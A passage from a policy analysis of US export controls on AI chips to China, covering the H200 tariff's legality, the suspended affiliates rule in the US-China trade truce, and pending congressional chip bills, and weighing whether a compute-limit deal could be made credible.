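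Nvidia may have paid nothing for the first of these quarters, given its position on the missing regulation. The July 2026 figure comes from the company's statement that less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue came from sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

The $600 million estimate is probably too high. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper products, which may include weaker chips that the tariff doesn't reach. Customs also bases tariffs on the value declared at the border, which can be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays.

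A Reuters report, cited by Financial Express, suggests otherwise. It found about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If all of them had passed through American customs at an assumed $25,000 each, the tariff would have been $3.75 billion. But $2.4 billion would buy only about 96,000 chips at that price, so most of the 600,000 were either unsold stock or chips Nvidia had not sold under these licences.

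### The legal objections

ECRA bars BIS from charging any fee "in connection with" a licence application, and former officials cited this ban against the 15 percent share within days. The tariff is harder to attack because Nvidia pays it to customs under a different statute. HotHardware expected it to face less legal scrutiny for that reason in *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*. Vivian Dong, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, disagrees. Her *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) argues that the government only moved collection from the licensing desk to the border.

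The tariff also faces a separate difficulty under Section 232. The proclamation rests on a finding that America makes too few chips for its own needs and depends on foreign ones. Taxing chips that enter only because the government insists on testing them does little to fix either problem, especially when nearly all the chips that Americans use are exempt. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the administration might be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the statute allows it to impose tariffs to adjust imports.

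The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from ..." The H20s could go straight from Taiwan to China, so the 15 percent share arguably fell outside the clause. H200s have to pass through the United States, which makes the 25 percent tariff possible but also makes the chips American exports. Dong thinks this strengthens the constitutional case against the tariff.

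The Supreme Court allows the government to charge exporters for services, but the charge has to match the service. In 1998 it struck down a fee on cargo leaving American ports because the fee resembled a tax, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* A charge of a quarter of a chip's value has no obvious relation to the cost of testing the chip, and the administration does not appear to have claimed that it does.

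The administration has publicly defended the charge mainly through the proclamation itself, which presents it as an ordinary security tariff. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders could add that the tariff is not simply a price for a licence, because it might apply to some chips for domestic use and would not apply to any chip that Nvidia made in America and sold to China. Courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on Section 232. The Supreme Court also confirmed in February 2026 that this section authorises duties, in the same decision that struck down Trump's tariffs under an emergency powers law.

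The Congressional Research Service, which does not speak for the administration, called the charge's legality debatable under ECRA and Section 232 and uncertain under the Constitution. Opponents seem to have the stronger argument on whether the charge is a fee for permission, since Trump announced the permission and the price in the same post. Congress could settle the statutory questions by amending both laws, but it cannot authorise a tax that violates the Export Clause.

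### What a lawsuit would do to the licences

By late March 2026 no court appeared to have interpreted the ban on licence fees. Two Nvidia shareholders had sued the company in Delaware that January, arguing that ECRA forbids the payments, but they asked only for access to company records. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, because the government might refuse the licences if it could not charge for them.

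Some parties might challenge the charge in order to end the chip sales. Dong argues that anyone harmed by the licences can challenge it, because Trump's statements suggest that he would not have granted them without the charge. Her examples include rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computers to Chinese customers, AI laboratories competing with Chinese ones, and American buyers facing higher prices. States that tax Nvidia's profits could also claim lost revenue, though they would want to end only the charge, not the sales.

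The ban on fees gives opponents a specific prohibition to cite against BIS, which Dong says earlier plaintiffs lacked. A licence that comes with a payment is therefore more exposed to a lawsuit than a free one. Beijing could lose relief in a new way, through a lawsuit in which it has no part and over a payment it never made. The risk is small for now because Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November, so a competitor would struggle to show that the licences were about to harm it.

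### Revenue as a reason to keep sales open

Payments to the Treasury could help make permission last because people are slower to end an arrangement that pays them. A president who stopped the sales would have to give up the income and explain why. This would restrain a president only if the income were large enough to notice.

The charge brought in at most $0.6 billion in its best quarter, about 0.5 percent of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for those three months. The federal government takes in more than $5 trillion a year, or roughly $0.6 billion an hour, so the charge's best quarter equaled at most about one hour of federal receipts. Nvidia recorded $11.8 billion of income tax in the July quarter, nearly twenty times as much as the charge, although some of that tax goes to states and foreign governments.

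Larger sales would still have raised little compared with federal receipts. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered all of the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May, at $25,000 each, the charge would have raised about $5.5 billion, or 0.1 percent of a year's federal receipts. Delivering all 3.4 million chips that the companies requested would have raised about $21 billion, or 0.4 percent.

The payments also come at the wrong time for a compute deal. The Treasury collects them while chips are arriving, but Beijing most needs reassurance later, when it has reached the ceiling and is buying little beyond replacements. By then the Treasury would have kept what it had collected and could expect little more. BIS, which decides on the licences, never depends on the money.

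The charge also cuts the profits of Nvidia, the company with the strongest interest in keeping sales open. Nvidia (2026) told investors that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. If the H200 earned the company's gross margin of about 75 percent before the tariff, and customs charged the full sale price, the charge would take a third of the gross profit. On $2.4 billion of sales, Nvidia would keep $1.2 billion instead of $1.8 billion. It would earn more by selling the same chips to American customers, who are exempt.

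The revenue argument is stronger as a point about politics than about the budget. The charge let Trump present the H200 decision as a gain for taxpayers, so he would look foolish if he later called the same sales a danger. But a successor who had opposed the deal would not have this problem, and could cite the payments as a reason to end it.

### Permission with a price

Critics drew the opposite lesson from the 15 percent share. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said it signaled to China and America's allies that US security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told Gordon that decisions about what to ban now seemed to follow political whim rather than careful estimates of Chinese military power. If the critics are right, Beijing should expect the terms to change whenever someone in Washington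 sees an advantage in changing them.

The payment rate rose from 15 to 25 percent in four months, although Washington was also offering a much more powerful chip. The historian Chris Miller had predicted in August that a backlash would discourage further loosening, but Trump decided in December to allow H200 sales. He still refused to sell Blackwell chips, which would have raised far more money, so security reasons had not necessarily disappeared.

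### What happened in November 2026

The rule on rented computing somewhat supports the revenue argument, because it restricted a business that paid the Treasury no special charge and left alone H200 sales, which were subject to the tariff. Bessent, whose department helped to write the rule, told CNBC four days after BIS announced it that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". But rented computers gave Chinese firms access to more powerful chips than the H200, and Megaspeed, the company in the scandal, rented out computing power. Either fact explains the decision to restrict rentals and not H200 sales at least as well as the tariff does.

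The rule also put more tax revenue at risk than the tariff was bringing in. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's income tax has recently been about 12 percent of its revenue, so the loss could have reduced its tax by $5 billion to $8 billion a year. The tariff would have raised at most $2.4 billion in a full year at its October rate. Kress replied that other customers would buy the chips. If she is right, restricting Chinese buyers will cost the Treasury almost nothing for as long as AI chips are scarce.

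When Nvidia ended its H200 shipments, the Treasury lost up to $0.6 billion a quarter, and there was no public sign in the following days that officials asked the company to resume. Nvidia stood to lose about twice as much as the Treasury and gave no reason for stopping.

The critics' argument also fits the November decision poorly. Washington did not raise the rate or offer data centres a paid exemption from the new rule. The exceptions it wrote depended on who the customer was and what the company reported. In this decision at least, officials do not seem to have been seeking payment.

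## The trade truce and the suspended affiliates rule

Tariff revenue gave Washington little reason to keep relief in place, but access to Chinese rare earths may give it more. In November 2025 BIS suspended a new rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in return China suspended new export controls on rare earths and other materials. The rule's suspension was undoubtedly part of an exchange with Beijing, whereas US officials had contradicted one another about whether the H20 was. This makes the suspension the clearest case of Washington easing an export control as part of a bargain.

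### The 50 percent rule

Until September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied its Entity List only to the foreign companies it named and their branches. A legally separate subsidiary could keep buying American goods unless BIS listed it too. BIS thought this invited evasion, because a listed company could set up a new subsidiary and BIS then had to publish another rule to cover it. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the affiliates rule, automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. BIS borrowed the test from the Treasury, which has long used it for financial sanctions.

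Suppose two listed Chinese firms hold 30 percent and 20 percent of a third company that BIS has never listed. BIS adds their stakes together, and the total reaches the 50 percent threshold, so the rule covers the third company. If the stakes were 30 and 19 percent, the rule would not cover it, but BIS would treat holdings of that size as a warning sign that the seller must look into.

The rule also covers indirect ownership. If two listed firms together own half of a company, and that company owns half of another, the rule covers both, although the listed firms' combined indirect stake in the second is only 25 percent. If the owners face different restrictions, BIS applies the strictest ones, even if the more restricted owner holds the smaller stake. Sellers have to find out who owns their customers, and BIS can penalise them for violations they did not know about.

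BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by only 245. That probably understates the rule's effect, because BIS generally reviews applications for listed companies under a presumption of denial, and many sellers would stop selling rather than apply. The effect on AI chips would be modest, since the most advanced ones already need a licence for any buyer in China. The rule matters more for the ordinary tools, parts and software that unlisted subsidiaries can still buy. The suspension is therefore indirect evidence about chip relief, though it comes from the same office and relies on the same powers under the same statute.

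### From Geneva to Busan

By April 2025 the United States and China had raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent. In Geneva that May they agreed to cut the tariffs steeply for 90 days. China also promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April, which American officials took to include its new export licensing rules for seven rare earths. The joint statement contained no American promise about export controls.

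Within three weeks each government was accusing the other of a breach. Trump wrote on 30 May that China had "totally violated" the agreement, and his officials complained that rare earths were not arriving. On 2 June China's Commerce Ministry replied that Washington had undermined the Geneva consensus by warning companies against using Huawei's AI chips, halting sales of chip-design software and cancelling Chinese students' visas. Under the agreement's text Washington had the stronger case, because it had promised nothing in Geneva about any of these measures. But China could reasonably say that a truce means little if one side keeps adding restrictions that the text does not mention.

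The June agreement ended the software letters and settled that dispute for a while. More talks followed in Stockholm and Madrid, and the two governments extended the tariff pause to 10 November. BIS then brought the affiliates rule into force on 29 September, two weeks after the Madrid round. The rule's docket number appears to be dated 9 May 2025, the day before the Geneva meeting began, so officials had probably been working on it through every round. It may therefore not have been a response to the talks.

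Ten days after the rule took effect, China announced its broadest rare earth controls so far, adding five elements to the controlled list and covering some battery and graphite materials. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter article, notes that the controls also applied for the first time to foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, as US rules have long applied to foreign chips made with American technology. The Commerce Ministry said that Washington had introduced a series of restrictions since the Madrid talks and that the affiliates rule had affected thousands of Chinese companies. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the Chinese controls a power grab over global supply chains, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff.

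Negotiators agreed on the outline of a truce in Kuala Lumpur in late October, and Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Bessent announced the suspension of the affiliates rule in a television interview that day, before BIS had published anything (ArentFox Schiff, 2025). The White House fact sheet that followed covered the suspension in a single sentence.

The two governments published differing accounts of what they had agreed. The White House said that China would issue general licences amounting to the removal of controls it had imposed since 2023. China's Commerce Ministry mentioned suspending only the October measures. According to Global Rift, the seven rare earths that China put under licensing in April 2025 still need a licence. They include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets.

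### A suspension that ends by itself

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the affiliates provisions from the EAR on 10 November 2025 and scheduled their return for 10 November 2026, with that change "extending indefinitely". The restrictions would have returned without any new decision in Washington. The pause was not guaranteed to last the full year, because BIS could reinstate the rule at any time without further notice, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026).

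On 23 September 2026 Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. Five weeks later BIS had still not published a matching extension, according to a briefing by another law firm, Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The extension it filed on 5 November changed the end date but not the text of the rule. BIS also said it would wait until later rulemaking to consider the public comments it had received on the rule a year earlier. So a year into the truce, BIS had not narrowed the rule or said whether it ever would.

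BIS had published no further change by late November, when an article in The National Law Review still listed the rule as due to return in January. The article advised exporters to review open orders with delivery dates on or after 10 January and to check that their contracts let them hold or cancel shipments. It cited a former BIS official as saying that major companies were already rewriting contracts. Crowell & Moring even told clients that they still had to investigate a customer's unclear ownership, although BIS had suspended all the rule's changes, apparently including that duty. Chinese buyers therefore bear some of the rule's burden while it is suspended, because careful sellers act as if it were about to return.

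### China's matching pauses

China also used temporary suspensions for its side of the truce. On 9 November 2026 it extended a set of suspensions by two months, and on 24 November it extended another. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists most of them.

| Suspended measure | Government | Pause now ends |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
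| Measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | United States | 9 January 2027 |
| Controls of October 2025 on rare earths and other materials | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Additional 24 percent tariff on American goods | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Port fees on US-linked ships | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Export controls on 16 American entities, and trade restrictions on 11 others | China | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
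| Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | China | 27 January 2027 |

Some of China's pauses only replace a ban with a licence requirement. A company sending sensitive goods to one of the 16 American entities must still apply to the Commerce Ministry, which promises to approve applications that meet its requirements. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund made the same point about gallium and the other minerals in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), where she read the November extension as prolonging a suspension of measures aimed at the United States, "not an elimination of China's export-control regime". She noted that China still forbids exports for American military use.

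This lets Beijing slow deliveries without ending any suspension, much as BIS could keep its H200 policy while approving only a quarter of the chips buyers wanted. American officials say Beijing has slowed deliveries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that Bessent and Greer complained to Vice Premier He Lifeng in early November that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly and in smaller volumes than they had expected. Bessent had also said in September that China was buying the soybeans it had promised but falling short on other farm goods.

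The dates in the table give Beijing a small advantage. Its ban on gallium and the other minerals returns 17 days after the affiliates rule, so China can see what Washington has done before its own deadline arrives. The first round of deadlines had the same gap, which mattered in November 2026.

### The test of November 2026

BIS released the rule on rented computing one week after it extended the affiliates pause. China's Foreign Ministry said the new restrictions "run counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

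The understanding that China had in mind seems to be unwritten. A Bloomberg report in The Business Times describes a tacit agreement that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and critical minerals would keep flowing to the United States. The commitments Washington published covered the affiliates rule, tariffs and shipping. By that standard, Washington kept its word in November even though it tightened chip controls. The quarrel after Geneva had followed almost the same course.

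Beijing could have retaliated without any announcement by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November. Expiry could have hurt the United States, because China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors. But China had even more at stake. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027. China extended the suspension anyway, three days before it was due to expire.

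Chinese scholars quoted in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* explained this as patience. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said different US agencies had "different practices" and China was waiting to see what Washington decided. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while holding "a re-escalation switch". According to the article, Xi wants stable relations before a party leadership congress in 2027.

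Both governments have therefore kept every suspension they put in writing, through a scandal, a new chip rule and an American midterm election, most likely because each still held something the other needed. But Washington's promise was easier to keep than it looks. BIS had enforced the affiliates rule for only six weeks before suspending it, and American exporters welcomed the suspension. Keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China has been US policy under two presidents, and an administration would find it much harder to leave that policy suspended for years.

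The tariff part of the truce has been less stable. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs at issue in February 2026, and on 25 November Washington announced plans for new ones on several trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20 percent rate for China. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that total rates would not exceed those in existing trade deals. China's Commerce Ministry reserved the right to respond. If the new tariffs stay within the agreed rates, Washington will have changed their legal basis but kept the substance of its promise, though Beijing cannot be sure of that until it sees the final rates.

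### Could a compute limit rest on two-month terms?

The first suspension lasted a year and the second lasts two months, which does not necessarily mean that trust has fallen. When he announced the extension, Bessent said he and He Lifeng had met to see whether they could reach "a bigger deal", and a short extension keeps pressure on both sides to finish one. But if the governments keep renewing the suspension for two months at a time, it could lapse at any of six deadlines a year.

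In the earlier model, which used invented figures, China could accept a deal with a revocation risk of up to 22 percent a year. If Washington renewed relief once a year, each renewal would need at least a 78 percent chance of going through. With six renewals a year, each would need about a 96 percent chance, because 0.96 multiplied by itself six times is 0.78. A 90 percent chance each time would give the deal only a 53 percent chance of surviving its first year. The true odds are unknown, and renewals would probably not be independent, since two governments that have just renewed a pause usually have good reason to do it again. Even so, relief granted for short terms would have to be renewed more reliably than the record on chips suggests it would be.

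The truce works on these terms because either side can undo its part quickly and loses little by complying. If the affiliates rule returned in January, China could restore its October controls that week, after a fourteen-month pause. A compute limit would be much harder for China to undo, because inspectors would keep what they had learned and any factories Huawei had postponed would take years to build. A Chinese cloud company could not sensibly plan a data centre around chips it might be unable to buy or maintain nine weeks later.

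Frequent deadlines would also give Washington repeated chances to ask for more, such as a lower ceiling or extra inspections. China could make similar demands by threatening to end inspections, and because it would already have received chips, carrying out the threat would do less harm to Beijing than to Washington.

Rare earths might offset some of this. If Beijing tied the pauses in its mineral export controls to chip relief as well as to the affiliates rule, an American official who withdrew the relief would risk a magnet shortage, which would worry carmakers and the Pentagon far more than the lost tariff revenue. This kind of pressure has worked for China before, with its mineral controls preceding American retreats in June, July and November 2025. But the leverage may not last as long as a compute limit would need to. Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare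 earths it needs within ten months. That is almost certainly too optimistic, since China still does more than 90 percent of the refining, but Washington is trying hard to reduce its dependence, and a compute limit meant to constrain China in the 2030s would depend on American officials still fearing a shortage then.

Adding chips to the truce would tie chip relief to the truce's other disputes. Washington could cite slow magnet shipments or missed farm purchases as grounds for letting the relief lapse, even while inspectors were reporting that China had stayed under its compute limit. A large package can also protect its parts, as it did in November, when neither government wanted to lose the rest of the deal over one dispute. A compute limit would depend on both governments still feeling that way at every deadline.

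## What Congress could do to a deal

So far, the executive branch has been able to ease the chip controls and reverse each easing without Congress. Congress may soon limit this power. Its leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century and that often includes unrelated measures. If the chip bills become law, a president who wanted to trade chips for a compute limit would have to work within restrictions that only Congress could lift.

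As of 4 December 2026, the three bills were not law. Negotiators had not released the final text of the NDAA, so neither chamber had voted on it. The reporter Maggie Eastland wrote that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed, and that negotiators had made minimal changes to them. The previous year's compromise text came out on 7 December, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025), and Trump signed it eleven days later, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. On a similar timetable, the chip bills would become law before Christmas.

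The chip measures seem to have broader support than the bill that carries them. The House passed its version of the NDAA by only 216 votes to 212, largely on party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In July, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate on the Senate version because of its cost and the Iran war. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the most important chip bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, by 42 votes to 2 in January, and in November House leaders of both parties backed adding chip limits to the final text.

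### The narrower bills

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate passed it in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. At a hearing on 3 December 2026 its sponsor, the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

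BIS has since put a similar priority for American buyers into its H200 rule, so the GAIN AI Act would now mainly prevent a later BIS from dropping that condition. If chips were scarce during a compute deal, China's deliveries would wait behind American orders, and Washington could miss a promised quantity without any official deciding to break the promise.

The No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act is not among the three bills that negotiators cleared, but the AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on the strongest chips would do much of what the first bill's title describes.

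The Chip Security Act, which negotiators did clear, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The bill is aimed at smuggling and would add a condition to relief, not forbid it. It might even help a compute deal, because inspectors could check part of China's declared stock against the tracking records, though Huawei's chips would not appear in them. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such tracking mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to run software that can locate its processors, which weakens that objection.

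The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies, whose companies include ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. The administration would then have to impose its own controls on foreign equipment. Eastland reports that negotiators softened one provision, so that these companies would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China instead of being banned from servicing them.

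Under the MATCH Act, a president could still license H200s but would have less freedom to offer China relief on chipmaking tools. If the act made it harder for Huawei to expand, American chips would be worth more to Beijing and a ceiling would be a smaller sacrifice, so the yearly gain from a deal would rise in the earlier model. But passing a new restriction during negotiations would raise the assurance dilemma.

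### How the AI OVERWATCH Act works

The fullest version is the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks introduced in April with Elizabeth Warren and other senators from both parties. It would add a section to ECRA and sort data-centre chips into two groups.

"Covered" chips include any with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and weaker ones that have fast memory or pack a lot of performance into a small area. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, well above the 4,800 limit. The H20's is about 2,370, just under one of the lower limits, but its fast memory would probably qualify it as covered. "Restricted" chips are those with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the limit BIS used in January, and those above a similar limit on performance for their size. They include the main Blackwell chips.

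The bill also restricts any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reaches the lower performance limits. Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit just under the line, as it did with the H20. But the ban would also cover new chips no stronger than the H200, so China could buy only older models, and the list would shrink as Nvidia stopped making them. Eventually, no chips would be left to deliver under a compute deal meant to last into the 2030s unless BIS changed the definitions.

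Before licensing a covered chip for a Chinese buyer, BIS would have to send two committees of Congress the application and the proposed licence, including the quantity, the buyer and the conditions. It would then have to wait 30 days, or 60 if it sent the papers between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress is usually away for much of the time. The bill would forbid general licences, so BIS could not approve a whole class of sales at once. The rules would also apply to buyers outside China whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

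For each sale, BIS would also have to certify, among other things, that the government has no information that the buyer has supported, or will support, China's military, intelligence or surveillance work, even indirectly. That would be hard to certify for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu or BYD, which are on the Pentagon's list of military-linked companies.

The bill would also require an official to certify that a sale won't harm America's lead over China in total installed computing power. Any large sale narrows that lead a little, so an official might hesitate to sign. Signing would be much easier if China had agreed to a compute limit that kept its total below America's. On this point the bill favours relief granted in exchange for such a limit, rather than the unconditional sales that BIS approved in 2026.

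The bill would require BIS to refuse every application for restricted chips, and it contains no waiver that a president could use in an emergency or at a summit.

The bill would also end every existing licence to sell covered chips to Chinese companies on the day it became law, regardless of the buyer's conduct. BIS would then have to refuse new applications until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. The bill sets no deadline for that plan, so an administration could prolong the freeze by leaving it unfinished.

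### How the versions differ

The original House version of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) did not require BIS to refuse licenses for any group of chips. It relied on a joint resolution of disapproval, which lets both houses of Congress block an executive decision, subject to the president's veto. The committee that voted 42 to 2 in January kept the resolution and added a ban on licenses for some chips, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* by the lawyer Joe Khawam (2026). The April Senate bill kept the ban but has no procedure for a resolution.

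The version in the July defence bill appears milder. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), which reproduces a statement from the senator, describes certifications that a sale won't reduce American supply, take factory capacity, break existing rules on customers or give unauthorised parties remote access. These resemble conditions BIS already sets for the H200, and they require much less of an official than the April bill's certification about military links.

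| Provision | House bill, December 2025 | House committee, January 2026 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Senate defence bill, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 30-day notice | 30-day notice, 60 in summer | 30-day notice, 60 in summer | Certification to Congress before approval |
| Blackwell | 30-day notice | BIS must refuse | BIS must refuse | BIS must refuse, for 18 months by Banks's account |
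| Resolution of disapproval | Yes | Yes | No | Not in Banks's summary |
| Existing licences | End | End | End | Not in Banks's summary |
| Earliest change to the definitions | 18 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy | 18 months, if the shorter ban refers to this clause |

Reports differ on how long the ban in the December text would last. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that the revised text would permanently bar China from buying the most powerful chips or using them remotely. Eastland wrote a few days later that the ban on sales would last "at least 18 months".

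Both reports could be describing the same text. In the April bill, the order to refuse restricted chips has no end date. But 24 months after Congress receives the strategy, BIS could rewrite the definition of a restricted chip and raise the limit above Blackwell. To do so, it would need a majority vote of an interagency committee, an updated strategy, 30 days of consultation with Congress and a finding that the change did not harm national security. *Tech* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, says the July defence bill cut the ban from two years to 18 months, which is consistent with a change to this 24-month period. If the final text works the same way, BIS would gain the power to loosen the ban after 18 months, but a later administration could decline to use it.

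### One deal under the new laws

Suppose a president promises China H200s now and Blackwells later in return for a compute limit. Under current law, BIS could allow both sales through rules and licences, and would at most have to notify Congress. The table compares current law with the bills, using the April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act.

| Step | Today | Under the bills |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the deal | The president decides | No change |
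| Ship H200s under existing licences | Allowed | Forbidden, because the AI OVERWATCH Act ends those licences |
| Grant new H200 licences | BIS decides | Delayed by the freeze, then by at least 30 days for each licence; the GAIN AI Act would put American orders first |
| Deliver the H200s | Allowed under the licence | Allowed, with tracking under the Chip Security Act |
| License Blackwells | BIS changes its policy, after notice to Congress | Forbidden until BIS can and does change the definition |
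| Ease controls on chipmaking tools | BIS can change its own rules | Restricted by the MATCH Act |

Suppose also that the president signs the NDAA on 18 December 2026 and the administration submits its strategy on 1 March 2027. The freeze on H200s lifts on 15 March. If BIS notifies Congress that day, it can issue the first licence on 14 April, so the first half of the promise is about four months late.

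Blackwells would take much longer. With an 18-month lock, BIS could change the definition from 1 September 2028. Blackwells would then become covered chips, and each licence would need its own notice to Congress. Trump would have a little over four months left in office to finish this process. With a 24-month lock, the earliest date is 1 March 2029, about six weeks after he leaves office, so only his successor could keep the promise. To deliver any Blackwells himself under the longer lock, he would have to submit the strategy by 20 January 2027.

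The president could still offer something in place of Blackwells, such as more H200s. The defence-bill version of the ban also has provisions against remote access, supported by Senator Dave McCormick, so renting Blackwells to Chinese companies in foreign data centres may not be a way around it. To keep the original promise on time, a president would need Congress to pass another law.

Beijing should therefore heavily discount any promise of Blackwells while the bills are pending. If they pass, at least some of the uncertainty will end. A deal signed in November 2026 would have faced a high chance of Congress cancelling its H200 licences within weeks, far above the 22 percent a year that China could tolerate in the earlier model. A deal signed after the act took effect would not face that risk, though it would offer less.

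### The arms-sales record

The AI OVERWATCH Act borrows its system of review from the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed congressional oversight of major weapons sales since 1976. Under the older law, the government must notify Congress, usually 30 days before approving a large sale, and Congress can stop the sale with a joint resolution. Khawam, who worked on export controls as a State Department lawyer, counts about 300 such resolutions, none of which has blocked a sale.

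Congress can pass a resolution with simple majorities to block a sale, but the president will usually veto it because he wants the sale. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes.

The December 2025 House bill sets an even harder test, because Congress would have to enact the resolution within the 30 days. The bill would give a resolution priority on the floor of both houses, but the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If he used them all, Congress would have to pass its resolution in about the first two and a half weeks and override the veto almost immediately.

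Congress has more influence over arms sales before it receives formal notice. The State Department informally tells the committees about planned sales, typically 20 to 40 days in advance, and their staff question officials about the buyer. If a committee's chair or senior minority member places a "hold" on a sale, the department generally doesn't send the formal notice until it has settled the dispute with that member. Holds have no legal force, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

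The chip bill does not create an informal stage, and Khawam doubts that one would develop under an administration that opposes the policy. If one did, it could affect a compute deal more than the resolution would. A single committee chair could then delay a shipment for weeks without a vote or a public explanation, and Beijing would know only that the chips had not arrived.

### Does surviving review make relief more believable?

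Congressional review arguably makes a US promise to relax chip controls more credible. Relief that only the president supports can end when he leaves office. Beijing might expect relief to last longer if Congress has reviewed a sale and let it through, which does not happen with an ordinary BIS licence.

But almost every sale passes this test, so passing it is weak evidence about Congress's hostility. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an even chance that Congress is hostile enough to end relief within a few years. If a hostile Congress would block a given sale only 2 percent of the time and a tolerant one never would, Beijing's estimate falls from 50 percent to 49.5 percent after the sale goes through.

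How Congress votes is more informative. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hostile Congress would pass a resolution of disapproval 60 percent of the time and a tolerant one 5 percent. If a vote comes and the resolution fails, Beijing's estimate that Congress is hostile should fall to about 30 percent. If the resolution passes and the president vetoes it, the estimate should rise to about 92 percent. The chips can be shipped either way, but in the second case Beijing has learned that most of Congress wants the relief to end. The April Senate bill has no procedure for forcing such a vote, so it would delay sales without producing this information.

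BIS would have to notify Congress and wait before granting a licence, but it could still revoke one overnight by letter without telling Congress. The April bill does not require BIS to approve a sale, even one that meets every condition. Banks says his bill would write the H200 rule's controls into law, but it omits the rule's commitment to consider applications case by case, which is the part Beijing would value.

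A deal built from small steps is more exposed to Congress because each licence would be reviewed separately. If BIS licensed the chips in quarterly batches over four years, Congress would review them 16 times. Even if each review had a 98 percent chance of passing without a block or a serious delay, the chance that all 16 would do so is only about 72 percent. One large licence at the start would need only one review, but it would permit all the chips before China had shown that it would keep to the ceiling. The administration could instead grant a large licence with staged deliveries written into its conditions, which would need one review and keep most of the protection of small steps.

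Congressional review would help Washington in one way, by making its refusals more credible. A president who could not legally allow Blackwell sales could truthfully tell Beijing so, and China would have less reason to hold out for the chips. This is Schelling's point about the power to bind oneself. Review would not make American promises more credible.

A compute deal would also give Washington sensitive information about who in China owns which chips, and the bill would send committees the name of every licensed buyer and the number of chips involved. Brian Mast, who introduced the House bill, showed in November that a chairman can publish such records. Chinese buyers would have to assume that Congress might make their purchases public.

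### After the midterm elections

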